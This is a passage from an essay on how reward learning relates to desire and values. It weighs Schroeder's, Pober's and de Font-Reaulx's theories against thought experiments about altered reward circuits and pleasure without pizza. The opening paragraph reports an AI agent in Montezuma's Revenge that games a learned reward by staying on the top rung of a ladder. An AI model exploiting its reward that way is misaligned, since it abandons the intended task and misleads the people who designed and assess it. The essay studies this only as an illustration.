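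Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, if the visit is rewarding enough and rare enough. The proof covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the best outcomes are hard to repeat and an unpleasant step towards them is easy to repeat. They point to an agent that another group trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned function rewarded it for being close to success, so it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

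Anyone who infers a person's values from her choices can easily fall into this confusion, because people choose things for what they lead to. In another of Marklund and colleagues' examples, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A common method of inferring rewards from choices assumes that only immediate rewards matter to her, so it concludes that she likes vegetables. If people choose between single steps by how good a position each leaves them in, the method recovers the value function, up to a constant.

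A real critic would not lead the woman to stay at the bus stop. In the earlier example, where the stop's value was 8, another spell of waiting would produce a prediction error of −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −1.8, while catching the bus would produce an error of 0. Her critic's estimate is a good guide to what she should do next unless she, or someone acting for her, treats it as the quantity to accumulate.

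### Means that people come to love

One could reply that people come to care about some of their means for their own sake. Rigoli gives the example of someone who runs both for her health and because she enjoys it. His acquired incentives are also means that have become ends. In one case, rats kept working for a cue associated with food even after the food had become repellent to them. Even innate rewards have a similar history. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists often explain the appeal of food and play by their indirect contribution to reproduction, but nobody concludes that people want food only as a means to having children.

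The reply is right that means, such as a bus stop, can become ends, but something other than the critic's estimate must distinguish the means that have become ends from those that haven't. Suppose a bus enthusiast waits at the same stop, and waiting is worth 3.5 to her and the visit only 5. Her critic's value for the stop is 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8, the same as the first woman's. If the bus company closed the route and offered both women a free taxi, only the enthusiast would lose something she valued.

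### The reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that what a person wants for its own sake is whatever her brain treats as a reward. He later developed this view with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). "Reward" has a technical meaning here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

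Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then on their theory he wanted the smile, probably because it expressed her approval. He did not want the signal itself. The theory therefore gives reward a much larger role in desire than shard theory does, without implying that people are trying to stimulate their own brains.

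It also separates ends from means. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Three Faces of Desire*, an intrinsic desire must be able to keep driving learning without depending on an association with something else. The bus stop would stop driving learning once it no longer led to the friend. Radioman has no desire to turn radios on unless their being on drives learning in him.

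According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *In Praise of Desire*, a desire on this view need not involve a push to act or any feeling of pleasure. One obvious objection is that a creature could then desire sunny days without enjoying them, regretting cloudy ones or being moved to do anything about the weather, as long as representations of sunshine drove its learning. Most people would not consider this a desire.

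Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, a category that scientists discover rather than define in advance. People could identify water by its look and taste long before chemists found that it was H₂O. Likewise, people identify desires by their usual effects on action, feeling and thought, and Schroeder thinks neuroscience has found the common cause of these effects in the dopamine system. On this view, a desire could exist without its usual effects.

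This may be acceptable for desire but is harder to accept for caring. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska says that caring about someone includes acting for that person's good, being glad when they do well and noticing how they are. A brain state that caused someone to learn to seek a friend's good, but never moved him to act or gave him pleasure, would lack most of these features. The proposed common cause is also less certain than it was in 2004, since dopamine can signal errors in predicting neutral cues.

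The review of *Three Faces of Desire* also objects that Schroeder shifts between two meanings of "reward". Ordinary rewards are things people earn or knowingly work for, while psychologists use the word for anything that reinforces behaviour, even if the animal is unaware of it. Schroeder starts from the truism that getting a reward means getting something one wants, and infers that a theory of reinforcement must reveal what wanting is. The review adds that he can drop this argument and rely on the neuroscience, but then his case depends on dopamine being the common cause he takes it to be.

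The other problem concerns hunger. Because the appeal of food rises and falls with appetite, Schroeder treats the desire for food as a means of keeping quantities such as blood sugar at the right level. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that a hungry child who has never heard of blood sugar wants a roll only as a means of regulating such quantities.

### Expected or received reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. On his account, the system continually compares expected reward with received reward. He locates desire in the expectation, whereas they locate it in the response to received reward.

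In Pober's example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a boy and buys one years later. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, but she tries them to please her host and loves them. If received reward determines desire, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way, even as he unwrapped it. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge wanted anything that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly thought the bar would provide it. This reply allows for mistakes about one's own desires, but Pober thinks it misdescribes what Homer wanted when he bought the bar.

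His main argument is that a desire causes a person to try to get something, so it must be active before the person gets it. The response to received reward comes too late to do this. Expected reward is active beforehand, as when a trained monkey's dopamine neurons respond to the light that signals juice and not to the juice itself.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because an expectation can be true or false, and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The difference is that if it rains, a person should give up the belief but has no reason to give up the desire. A prediction inside the reward system could therefore serve as a desire if the brain uses it to guide action.

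Pober places desire in the expectation, but requires the brain to link the cue with the outcome it predicts. A person whose bus stop predicts a friend's company therefore desires the company, not the stop. Storing such links takes more than a single cached value, but experiments in which dopamine helped rats learn which particular reward was coming suggest that brains do store them.

The choice between the two versions affects how to judge addicts. Pober accepts evidence that repeated drug use makes the brain expect more reward from the drug than it delivers. For Arpaly and Schroeder, the extra motivation this produces is not part of the addict's desire, so he is less to blame for acting on it. On Pober's version it is part of his desire, so he can't be excused on those grounds. Even a correct theory of desire might not be a theory of values, however. An addict who hates his craving may well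 desire the drug as strongly as Pober thinks, but it would be strange to say he cares about the drug most.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that these difficulties come from using reward for two purposes. In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both what corrects the learner's estimates and what the learner tries to get. The brain's innate signals are simple enough to correct estimates, but people seem to aim at things like truth, fairness and their children's happiness.

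He rejects two ways of using one quantity for both roles. If people aim at the innate signals, then science and love are only means to them, and the ideal life consists of pressing a button that triggers them. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people have acquired, how they acquired those goals still needs explaining. Learning is the natural explanation, but in this framework learning already needs a target.

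De Font-Reaulx proposes that the target is a quantity he calls basic value, which the brain never observes directly but estimates using reward signals as evidence. He compares reward signals to the retinal signals that the brain uses to estimate how far away an object is. That estimate is about the object, not the retina.

Suppose a woman wonders whether a new colleague's company is worth having, and starts at even odds. If it is, an evening with him will produce a strong reward signal with probability 0.8, and if it isn't, with probability 0.3. After one rewarding evening, the probability that his company is worth having rises to

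(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Suppose she then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that produces a strong signal 80 per cent of the time in any company. The evening is no longer evidence for either possibility, so the probability returns to 0.5. A simple temporal-difference learner would have raised the cached value of his company in both cases. De Font-Reaulx uses the same reasoning to explain why a rational person would refuse the surgeon's wire, which would only give her misleading evidence about what is worth having.

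In his account, reasoning can also change what people want without any new reward. For example, a man wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. In the earlier essay on not knowing our own values, someone tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. She then hears that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, but she attributes the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects and partly restores her original opinion.

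The main weakness of the comparison with eyesight is that a person can check a misjudged distance by measuring it, but has no comparable way to check an estimate of basic value. De Font-Reaulx says he is not committed to basic value existing in the world. It is a quantity that the mind represents and that regulates motivation, as holiness might be for Kurt, an imaginary man who lives for holiness, which may not exist. This representation is enough to explain what Kurt does. But if nothing makes his estimates accurate, it is unclear in what sense a reward signal could mislead him.

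De Font-Reaulx notes that learning would fail if basic value for a person depended on healthy eating while her reward signal responded only to sugar. But we still need a reason to call health her true target and sugar a misleading sign. If the reason is that she would choose health on reflection, then reflection determines her values. If it is that other rewards point towards health, then reward seems to be more than evidence of what she values.

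A reader raised a similar difficulty in a discussion titled *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*. A sadist feels good whenever he hurts someone, but he doesn't endorse hurting people, so he avoids it. The feeling is strong and consistent evidence that hurting people has value for him. He could dismiss it as the product of a faulty innate circuit, as the woman dismisses her disgust at larvae. But he would need a reason to distrust this circuit more than the one that makes kindness feel good, and that reason would probably come from values he already has.

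### A change of innate reward overnight

We can compare the candidates by changing one and holding the others fixed. Imagine a woman who loves apple cake, her violin and her brother. While she sleeps, a surgeon alters her innate reward circuits so that sweetness, music and smiles no longer produce any reward, while bitter tastes, silence and cold do. He leaves all her learned circuits unchanged and doesn't tell her what he did.

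| What a value is | The next morning | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever innate circuits reward | Her values have already changed | Still the new values |
| The critic's estimates | Unchanged | Changed for whatever she has experienced again |
| Reinforced circuits | Unchanged | Weaker where acting on them has disappointed her |
| Explicit goals | Unchanged | Whatever she has decided in the meantime |
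| Whatever drives reward learning (Schroeder) | Changed wherever the learning signal depended on the altered circuits | The same, plus any new desires she has learned |
| Expected reward (Pober) | Unchanged, like Homer's desire in the shop | Changed as her expectations catch up |
| Basic value (de Font-Reaulx) | Unchanged, as are her beliefs about it | Unchanged, but the new signals have probably misled her about it |

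If a woman's innate reward circuits were altered at three in the morning, it would be odd to say that she stopped loving her brother at that moment, before she had any new thought about him. This counts against identifying values directly with innate reward. It is also a problem for Schroeder's view if her brother's happiness drove learning only through the altered circuits.

Her wants may still change sooner than the middle column suggests. Just as the sodium-deprived rats went to the salt lever at first sight, the woman might lose interest in the cake as soon as she saw it on the table. Some of her wants depend on how innate circuits respond to what she expects, so they can change even while her learned circuits stay fixed. If Byrnes is right, the thought of her brother could lose its appeal in the same way.

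If she hasn't found out about the operation by the end of the year, she may decide that she never cared for music as much as she had thought. If she does know, de Font-Reaulx's account implies that she should distrust her new reactions, as she would distrust her eyes while wearing distorting glasses. Shard theorists would expect her to have the operation reversed early, while her old concerns were still strong.

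Suppose instead that she finds out only after a year and declines to have it reversed, because she now likes her quiet life. Her former self would have been horrified. Reflection doesn't settle the matter, since she would have endorsed the music then and endorses the silence now. One can say that her values changed, or that the surgeon took them from her. The first description fits if her values are whatever currently guides her and has her approval, and the second fits if how she acquired them also matters.

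### Pizza without pleasure, or pleasure without pizza

The other thought experiment, in Turner's footnote, is a choice between eating pizza without any pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. He concedes that they would choose the pizza if people simply steered towards futures in which they had eaten pizza.

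The concession weakens the simplest version of Turner's account, in which rewarded evenings at the pizza shop make a person care about pizza itself. Shard theory also allows for caring about pleasure, but Turner had expected such concerns to be secondary, and this choice makes pleasure an important end in one of the most ordinary cases.

The choice is weaker support for the view that people want primary reward, because pleasure and the reward signal may differ. Turner doubts that pleasure is the same as the reward prediction error. A more direct test would offer the woman the signal without the feeling. Hardly anyone would pay for a brain change that made them more likely to buy pizza in future if they ate nothing and enjoyed nothing in the process.

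If values are the critic's estimates, the popular answer requires the critic to have learned to include expected pleasure in them. Schroeder can say that the experience of eating drives learning and was the real object of the desire. De Font-Reaulx has more difficulty explaining the answer. If the pleasure is only evidence that pizza is worth eating, then pleasure without pizza is false evidence, and a rational person should have no reason to want it. He would have to add that enjoyment also has basic value, which is plausible but makes the signal harder to distinguish from the target.

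A hedonic theory can explain the choice without making pleasure the only thing people want. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies analyses a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines. Few people want to eat a pizza without enjoying it, because imagining that is not very pleasant. But a woman may feel pleasure when she imagines her friend recovering from an illness, even if she imagines never hearing about it, so her desire is for the recovery and not for her own relief.

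The answer may well change with the example. Suppose the woman must choose between a world where her friend recovers but she never feels glad about it, and one where she feels glad because she wrongly believes her friend has recovered. Many people who would give up the pizza for the pleasure would choose the friend's recovery here. If so, they want pizza mostly for the enjoyment and their friends' health largely for its own sake, and an account of values has to allow for both.
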